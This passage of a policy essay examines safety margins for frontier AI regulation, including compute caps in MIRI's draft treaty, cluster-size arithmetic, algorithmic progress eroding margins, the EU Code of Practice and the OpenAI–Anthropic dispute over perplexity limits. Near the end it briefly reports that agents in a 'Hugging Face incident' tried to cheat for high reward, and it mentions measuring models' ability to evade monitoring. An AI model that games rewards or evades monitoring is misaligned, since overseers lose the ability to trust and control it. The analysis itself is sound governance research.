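The same equation gives a finite margin even if extinction is infinitely bad, as long as more AI also reduces some risks to survival. If *C* is infinite, *b*/*C* is zero, and without *g* the model would imply a ban on all training. With *g* included, someone who won't accept a higher risk of extinction for any other benefit can minimise the total chance of extinction by setting the limit where *f*(*x*) = *g*. At a *g* of 1%, that limit is again about 2.7 powers of ten below the central estimate.

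Sunstein is less opposed to strict limits on AI than his critique of the principle suggests. In *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) he called the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but allowed exceptions. By 2024 he thought strong protective measures were reasonable where the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he named AI as an example. His support depends on the cost, however. He warned that a society trying to eliminate every catastrophe of unknown probability could spend everything on the first one and have nothing left for lesser but still very bad harms, even those with a known 90% chance of happening.

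### Why engineers still use safety factors

Engineers have had a similar argument for decades. Critics of fixed safety factors, such as aviation's 1.5, want to replace them with a calculated probability of failure. The structural engineering paper *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argued that this probability is the only rational measure of safety, because strength and load both vary and so their ratio has no single value.

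Two beams can have the same safety factor but very different risks of failure. Suppose each has an average strength 1.5 times its average load, and strength and load both follow bell curves. If they vary by 10% around their averages in the first beam, it fails about one time in 360. If they vary by 5% in the second, it fails about one time in 70 million, a roughly 200,000-fold difference in risk. An engineer who knew only the safety factor might waste material on the second beam or trust the first one too much.

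But the figure of one in 70 million is reliable only if the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, where engineers have almost no data. If one beam in 10,000 contains a serious error that the calculation ignored, such as the wrong grade of steel, such errors probably account for nearly all the real risk. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, notes that probability methods should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still add separate rules for robustness and quality.

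Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that engineers need both probabilistic design and safety factors. Calculated probabilities help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures. But most applications are too uncertain for an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a safety factor as a practical method for reaching decisions from incomplete data, not a definition of what makes a decision right, so an engineer can use a factor of 1.5 without believing it is the correct number in any deeper sense.

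Negotiators of an AI treaty would have good reason to use a safety factor. Inspectors can check whether a training run is below a cap, whereas governments might argue for years over a probability curve, each tempted to draw the one that suited it. But somebody has to choose the factor without the kind of safety record that led aviation to 1.5. Calculated probabilities are still useful for comparing options, such as judging whether better tests would reduce the risk more than a lower cap.

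### How far the answer can move

People who disagree about every input can still agree on some consequences of the model. Under a bell curve with a high ratio of *C* to *b*, more uncertainty justifies a lower limit, as does a fatter tail. Evidence that narrows the estimate without lowering it justifies a higher limit. Governments could use these results in negotiations to agree in advance which findings would raise or lower a limit.

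The formula could not provide the limit itself. A fairly confident optimist might use a spread of 0.5 and a *C*/*b* of 100, which puts the limit about 30 times below the central estimate. Someone less confident, who counts the loss of all future generations, might use a spread of two and a *C*/*b* of a million. That puts the limit about eight billion times below the central estimate, which in practice would forbid nearly all large-scale training. No calculation can show which of them is right, because they disagree about values as well as facts.

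The formula is more useful in reverse, as a check on a proposed limit. Suppose a government sets its limit at a tenth of its central estimate of the danger level and admits that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a spread of one, there is a 16% chance that the danger level is below the limit. The margin would be right only if the catastrophe were about four times as bad as forgoing a tenfold increase in computation. Very few people would accept that ratio if the catastrophe is human extinction, so to justify the limit the government would have to show that it knows the danger level much more precisely than it has admitted.

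## How much margin do limits on computing power leave, and how fast does it shrink?

People who draft limits on training computation have mostly avoided estimating how much computation it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model. They set the cap near the amount used to train existing models, and expect the gap between the cap and the dangerous amount to cover their mistakes. Algorithmic progress narrows that gap every year unless governments lower the cap.

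### Why drafters count operations

Governments can find and count computing power before a model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). It quotes a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, and a developer can estimate the total arithmetic before training begins. Models trained with more computation have also tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call *scaling laws*, so the total is a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

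*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. Tests of a finished model can find only the dangers that the test designers thought of, whereas a cap on computation also stops models that would fail in ways nobody foresaw.

But scaling laws are only patterns in past data. A FLOP total leaves out the gains from longer reasoning that Caputo warned about, as well as the quality of the training data. There is no standard measure of data quality, so regulators can't simply add it to the rule. Researchers also disagree about which computation to count. Some would count only pretraining, while others would include later training and even running the model.

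In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had called that level a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that a limit of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss strong models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

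Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is right, the developers who train most efficiently can build the most capable models under the same FLOP limit.

### The main limits

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI did. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional" treaty, under which development above a limit could continue only while auditors found the risk acceptable. MIRI's draft also has a rule about hardware, which it measures in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second.

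| Rule or proposal | Limit | What happens above it | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | Stands in for capabilities that match the most advanced models |
| MIRI draft, training | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Below the level where the drafters expect danger with 2025 methods, with a buffer for progress |
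| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Governments cannot recall published models, but can stop large modifications |
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | Models of this size have appeared innocuous |
| MIRI draft, hardware | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility | Too slow for a banned training run, and more than hobbyists own |
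| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | An "imperfect" proxy for capability, to be lowered over time |
| Miotti | 10^21 FLOP | The developer must show that it follows safeguards, such as outside audits | The same |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No number | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Government AI safety institutes should set and revise it |

Other proposals fall in the same range. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest figure in their review is 10^26 FLOP, above which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report to the government.

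The EU's figure and MIRI's serve different purposes, so comparing them directly is misleading, and an official could sensibly support both. The EU wants to identify the most capable models and examine them, while letting developers continue. Its rule fails if a dangerous model falls below the threshold and escapes scrutiny. MIRI wants nobody to reach the danger level at all, so its cap has to leave a margin below that level.

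A fixed limit also becomes looser as training methods improve. Miotti proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in November 2023, and MIRI proposed the same limit in November 2025. If methods improved threefold a year, a training run of that size in 2025 could achieve as much as a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2023 methods. Miotti anticipated this and wanted governments to review the limit at least once a year.

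### Stopping below what people have survived

MIRI's cap is about a quarter of the computation used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and a fifth of that used for gpt-oss-120B, whose parameters OpenAI published. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025.

A cap below those models keeps new models within a range that people have already used without a catastrophe, whatever anyone estimates the danger level to be.

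Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. A government that agreed to MIRI's cap could keep its existing models but would have to stop replacing them with larger ones.

Critics can use the same evidence to argue for a cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher, unless the extra margin is needed to absorb later improvements in methods. But the evidence shows only that these models haven't caused a catastrophe as companies ran them, often with monitoring and with the parameters kept private. It doesn't show what would happen if a user added better tools or further training to a published model, which is why MIRI caps further training separately.

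Surviving existing models also doesn't show drafters how much larger a model they could safely allow, since nobody knows whether the danger level is twice the size of the largest model or a million times its size.

### How MIRI's numbers fit together

The hardware rule exists because inspectors cannot watch every computer. It is meant to ensure that anyone with an undeclared cluster would need too long to train a forbidden model. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that 16 H100s work at 40% of their maximum speed. They perform

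16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second,

or about 2 × 10^23 a year. At that rate the cluster takes five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to pass the monitoring level at 10^22.

Scher and colleagues estimate a smaller margin. They assume 50% use and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit but runs twice as fast on an H100. The cluster then needs two years to reach the ban threshold and 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold. Developers can't avoid the count by using 8-bit arithmetic, because the draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Two years is still long for a secret project, but a developer could plausibly wait that long.

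The monitoring rule is much easier to break in secret than the ban. The drafters accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. They want to monitor such runs partly to learn how methods are progressing and to avoid catching hobbyists by accident.

The limit on further training is the weakest of the three against a hidden cluster. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months at 40% utilization, or in about ten weeks under the drafters' assumptions. Their operator could start from a published model that someone else had trained with far more computation. If a treaty were signed later, published models would be more capable, so the same 10^23 FLOP might produce a more dangerous result.

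A developer could also combine several small clusters. Ten working together at 40% utilization would reach the banned amount of computation in six months. MIRI's draft forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they work on the same task or have fast enough connections, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites. But the margin still depends on inspectors noticing that the clusters are linked.

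The choice of sixteen was a compromise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement from If Anyone Builds It, notes that sixteen is "likely still safe for some time yet" but twice the "clearly-safe" limit in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which implies a limit of eight. Threefold progress a year would use up that factor of two in less than eight months.

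Scher and colleagues say that negotiators might have to return to a limit of eight chips per cluster. They chose sixteen partly because a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could pay, and because small clusters are hard to find. They think locating a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably feasible, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

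Other proposals would require monitoring only for much larger clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a threshold of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a cluster could reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP cap on training in seven hours. A threshold that high can help a government find the largest developers, but it is too high to enforce MIRI's cap.

### How long a margin lasts

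Suppose the danger level is *m* times the cap when a treaty begins, and that each year developers need *r* times less computation for the same capability. After *t* years the margin is *m* ÷ *r*^*t*. It reaches one, which means there is no margin left, when

*t* = log *m* ÷ log *r*.

Scher and colleagues take *r* to be three, citing a 2024 study of progress in language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues estimate *r* at about six.

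| Initial margin | Duration at threefold progress | Duration at sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 2,900 times | 7.3 years | 4.4 years |

The last row uses the margin of 3.5 powers of ten from the bell-curve example, and even that would run out within a decade. Each extra factor of ten in the margin adds only 2.1 or 1.3 years. Halving the rate of progress on this logarithmic scale doubles how long every margin in the table lasts.

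The fourfold gap between MIRI's cap and DeepSeek-R1 shows how quickly a small margin can disappear. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so with threefold progress a year, a developer working at the cap could have matched it by about April 2026. That would not have been dangerous in itself, since R1 had been released without causing a catastrophe. But after that, a permitted model could be stronger than R1, and the drafters would need evidence from larger models that it was safe.

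Kaplan's disclosure suggests how long permitted models would take to match those of 2026. A Claude model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used almost 100 times MIRI's cap. If the trends continued, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if progress were threefold a year, or 2.6 years if it were sixfold. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases its models had used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP (backslashN, 2026). For a model that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the wait would be 3.1 or 1.9 years.

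BackslashN worried that such efficient training undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, and a calculation of the cluster sizes needed supports the concern. Running at 40% of their peak speed, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in a year, and 2,400 can perform 3 × 10^25. Both clusters are smaller than the 10,000 or so H100s that Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find.

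In a reply on the same page, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest could have used more compute. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. The difference between the strongest models and typical ones matters because a cap needs to stop the most dangerous models.

Neither estimate of *r* is certain to hold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Developers also used more computation in those years, so methods alone may not have improved twice as fast. Still, the faster growth makes the older figure of three look optimistic as a basis for a treaty.

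Other evidence suggests the margin may shrink more slowly. Many improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning they help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times more efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave this way, developers held to 10^24 FLOP would gain less from them than the largest companies do. If their methods improved only twofold a year, a tenfold margin would last 3.3 years. Restricting large runs might also slow the discovery of methods that work only at large scale, although developers already know many of them.

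Davidson was asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and he thought scale dependence would probably slow that only slightly. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of progress at the sizes a treaty would permit. Regulators could get one by training models at the cap each year, under supervision and with the latest methods, and measuring how much they improve from year to year.

### Sudden jumps and computing power spent during use

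Average rates of progress can include large jumps from single discoveries. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, had cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues compare this to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would reduce a tenfold margin to a factor of 1.4, and if the computation needed then fell threefold per year, the remaining margin would last less than four months.

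Such a jump is worse for a treaty than the same improvement spread over two years. Gradual progress gives negotiators repeated warnings that the cap is becoming too loose. With a sudden jump, the margin could be nearly gone before officials agreed that anything had happened, particularly if the discoverer kept the discovery secret. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computation that a FLOP cap would not restrain it.

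The one safeguard against new methods in MIRI's draft is a list of approved techniques. Developers who train with more than 10^22 FLOP may use only those techniques, and inspectors check their code. If inspection works, a declared run at 10^24 FLOP gains nothing from an unapproved discovery. A developer who stays below 10^22 FLOP can use any method, but with 100 times less computation, a difference equivalent to 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The list therefore protects the margin better than the FLOP cap alone when developers are honest, but it can't stop someone with a hidden cluster.

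MIRI's draft leaves a larger gap by not capping the computing power spent on using AI models after training. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of maximum speed performs as much arithmetic in seven hours as the draft allows for a whole training run.

Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, but they warned that later models might. By December 2026, McCandlish was describing AI systems that had begun to do more of the research into algorithms. He warned that capabilities might therefore improve faster even if training runs did not grow much. The treaty MIRI designed for 2025 may already need stricter controls on use than its drafters hoped.

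### Ways to keep the margin from shrinking

One response is to lower the cap as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to keep the same margin. It would reach 10^22, the level at which monitoring now begins, after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if methods improve sixfold a year.

The hardware rule would have to tighten at the same pace. At threefold progress a year, the cluster that owners may keep undeclared would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one after about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. An ordinary PC would be as useful for forbidden training as 16 H100s were at the start after 3.5 to 4.6 years, or after 2.2 to 2.8 years at sixfold progress. Lowering the cap can therefore preserve a treaty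 for a few years, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, and so nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

If drafters write a schedule for lowering the cap into the treaty, they also have to guess how fast methods will improve. Suppose the cap falls threefold a year but methods improve sixfold. The margin then halves every year, and a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years. If progress slows to twofold a year, the margin grows by half each year, and the cap becomes needlessly strict.

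Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest instead that regulators lower the cap when a model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation, by an amount that reflects the gain. Regulators would not have to guess how fast efficiency will improve, and the tests would only need to measure general ability, which is easier than detecting every dangerous ability. But regulators would learn about an improvement only after someone had used it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a "substantial safety margin" because the tests are imprecise, but drafters would still need to decide how large it should be.

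Politics could defeat either method. The IAEA's significant quantities were provisional in 1977 and are still in use. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country could therefore block a lasting cut to a cap that had become too loose. The earlier version in *If Anyone Builds It* needed only a majority of a 15-member council. Negotiators could instead have the cap fall automatically unless both countries agreed to stop it, though a country that expected to oppose the scheduled cuts might refuse to sign.

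Governments could also slow the improvement of methods. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, which would seriously limit scientific freedom. But if the restrictions cut progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a tenfold margin would last 12.6 years instead of 2.1. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but see no alternative, since a cap on computation would not stop methods from improving. Enforcement would be difficult because a small team can make a discovery without a huge training run, and a country that cheated would have an advantage that others could not easily see.

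A milder version would limit the computing power that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for this kind of rule, using a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

According to this formula, cutting research computing power to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its previous speed. If progress had been threefold a year, a tenfold margin would then last 5.9 years. The rule would be less intrusive than a research ban, because governments would not need to judge the content of anyone's ideas. But if AI systems increased research labour tenfold, progress would be about 26% faster than before the cut. The exponents are assumptions, so the formula is better for showing what the rule's effect depends on than for predicting that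 effect.

The remaining option is to measure something other than computation. Perplexity, for instance, reflects better pretraining methods as well as larger runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing but thought it "directionally much better than just compute". A limit on measured ability would not loosen because developers became more efficient. However, inspectors can add up chips and hours before a run begins, but they can measure a model's abilities only after training has started, when the developer may already have the model the limit was supposed to prevent.

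## Can a margin be measured in what a model can do?

The alternative to capping computation is to limit the model's abilities and set a safety margin below that limit. The European Union already has such a rule, which explicitly requires a safety margin. It is in the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU AI Act.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models that the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", for now those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume that signatories comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral supported the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

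### A required margin without a number

Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to divide each serious risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For biological weapons, a low tier might be explaining textbook biology, and a high tier might be guiding a novice through making a virus. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

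The margin has to cover three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the developer has assessed it. The assessment may be wrong because testers failed to bring out everything the model could do, and it is less reliable if similar assessments have been inaccurate before. And safeguards may fail if someone circumvents, disables or subverts them.

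Aviation's factor of 1.5 covers far less, since engineers deal with bad calculations and faulty materials separately. A developer who follows the Code could also estimate each uncertainty separately and combine them, but Measure 4.1 does not require it. Nor does it set a number, requiring only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Developers may express that risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and a percentage margin can't be applied to words. The nearest equivalent would be to treat every moderate risk as if it were one tier higher.

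CSET points out that developers also choose how much risk is acceptable. They must commit to their criteria in advance, so they cannot loosen them just before a release. But two companies can follow the same Code and leave very different margins.

This vagueness is defensible because tests of dangerous abilities change every few months, and a number written in 2025 could have become outdated faster than the nuclear industry's limit on oxidised cladding. The Code instead requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The report must justify their decision, give details of the margin and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. If they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable,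 they must act before going ahead.

The Commission has had the power to fine developers of these models since August 2026. But outsiders can see little of what the reports contain. According to CSET, developers need to publish summaries only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Officials in Brussels can therefore compare one company's margin with another's, but independent researchers and other governments generally can't. A treaty would need more openness, because each country would want to know how much margin the others were leaving.

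### Testing the upper bound instead of the average

In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity made more specific recommendations. One was to compare the threshold with the upper end of a test's confidence interval rather than with the average result.

Suppose a regulator blocks the release of any model that can solve 30% of a set of problems about growing dangerous viruses. A model solves 24 out of 100. Its average is below the threshold, but it might have done better on another 100 problems of the same kind. The standard error is

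√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100) = 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far in each direction, from about 16% to 32%. The upper end is above 30%, so the model fails.

If the developer tested the model on 400 problems and it again solved 24%, the upper end of the interval would be about 28%, and the model would pass. The developer can therefore qualify for a narrower margin by measuring more carefully, as reactor owners did when they installed better flow meters. A regulator that looked only at averages would give developers no such incentive, because it would approve a model tested on ten problems as readily as one with the same score on a thousand.

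The confidence interval accounts only for chance in which problems were chosen for the test. If those problems are easier or harder than the work of making a real weapon, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Regulators would still need an allowance for that difference, and no statistical formula provides it.

The Berkeley researchers also recommended that developers who release a model's parameters set the threshold well short of expert level. A developer cannot recall published parameters, so the margin has to last as long as people keep copies. It also has to allow for users who remove the safeguards or add tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

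This margin restricts useful models. A model much less capable than an expert virologist could still help a hospital or a university that can't afford a private model or can't send patient data to an outside company. The threshold also prevents less harm if another developer has already published a model with the same abilities. The EU Code makes a similar allowance by exempting a model from its security requirements when a more capable one is free to download. But if every developer may match the least cautious one, a single careless release can remove the margin for all of them.

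### Buffers in company policies

AI companies began to use numerical margins before any government required them to. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and whenever a model's *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for improvements in method) had grown fourfold. The tests had to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger threshold. If a model narrowly passed, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 for other errors.

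In its 2023 framework, OpenAI called for new tests after each doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind aimed, in its 2024 framework, to test after each sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

These companies use *early-warning tests*, which are easier than the dangerous task. If a model can't answer a graduate student's questions about viruses, it presumably can't guide someone through making one. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. That May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The margin worked as intended, since Anthropic acted before it had proof that the model could give such help.

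Once most models pass an early-warning test, it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the alert level from a dangerous one. A company must then either treat every new model as dangerous or write a harder test. Each harder test is closer to the danger level and leaves less margin.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before its next test. Some flexibility was sensible, because effective compute is hard to calculate for a model that improves mainly through reinforcement learning. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

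In April 2025, OpenAI stopped assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Its revised framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Three months later, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

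Each change had a commercial or practical reason, and the companies announced them all. But a margin that a company can reduce under competitive pressure is least reliable when competition is most intense. A regulator could prevent this by setting the interval between tests and the size of the buffer, though it would have to revise both as testing improved.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

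*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), proposes how well a model predicts text as a more general measure than tests of specific dangers. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness it. If so, progress in prediction should indicate progress in general ability, including abilities that have no test yet.

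A model with a perplexity of two is, on average, as unsure of the next *token* (a word or fragment of a word) as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measures it on unpublished code that it keeps out of its training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

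Converted back to perplexity, the whole range is from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small measurement error could therefore matter a great deal.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes *common limits*, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a milestone for this understanding and monitoring, a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders later included such limits in a wider plan, which Constantin describes.

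Pachocki did not say at what loss the first limit should be set. A limit of 0.72, for example, would leave a margin of 0.02 above the window he is worried about. He admits he does not know which abilities will appear in that window, and that developers may not be testing for them. According to Mowshowitz, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss in the past either. Drafters can therefore define a limit in terms of perplexity, but they still have to guess the perplexity at which the danger begins.

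They would have to guess quickly, because at the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier pace, the same drop would have taken 2.7 years.

Unlike a cap on computation, a perplexity limit would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. Kaplan also notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could monitor the loss during a run and stop before exceeding the limit, which is not possible with a test that works only on a finished assistant.

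### Equal loss, unequal ability

In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, from the first Claude model to an unreleased one, and explained why he thinks a limit on loss would not be enough. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), his figures compare the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
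|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this training. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

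A limit of 0.89 would have led to both kinds of error with these models, forbidding GPT-4.5 and allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed that progress.

Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train the model or format the test. He adds that if a rule restricts pretraining alone, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A model trained by reward can learn to get a high score by cheating, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to do.

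Companies would also need a common scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, not their heights. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300. The loss per token would be 0.80 for the first and 0.62 for the second, so a rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim thinks a naive comparison would penalise Anthropic in this way, because it uses more tokens per word.

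That problem is easily solved by dividing the total by the number of characters. Agreeing on a test text is harder. It would have to be secret, recent, and large enough to measure small differences reliably. OpenAI admits that its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden fall in its loss is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

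### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would not affect. He took 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured how well the pretrained version of each predicted recent text (its perplexity). He then fitted a formula to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its perplexity and release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

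At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among all open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements outside pretraining amounted to about 52% of the overall pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which is some evidence against critics' suspicion that OpenAI's figures improved because newer models see more code in training.

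If the same relationship holds elsewhere, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Suppose the danger level is 20 points above the best permitted model when the cap takes effect. Developers would reach it in 1.5 years without a cap, at the open models' pace, and in 2.9 years with one, or between 2.2 and 4.2 years if the yearly gain is within Ivanov's interval of 4.8 to 9.0 points. A year or two of extra time is roughly what Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

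Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models, and his sample of 19 models is small. Those models also come from a period without a cap. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would move researchers and computing power to the later stages, and scores at a fixed perplexity might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year. The gain in time could therefore be much smaller than calculated.

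According to oaoage, Kaplan wants developers to track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree less than the headlines about their exchange implied, since Pachocki also wrote of "perplexity and other measurements". Using several measures makes it harder for a developer to stay below the limit by distorting one. But negotiators would have to choose a threshold for each and decide what to do when the measures give conflicting results, as happened with GPT-4.5 and o3.

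### What a test fails to bring out

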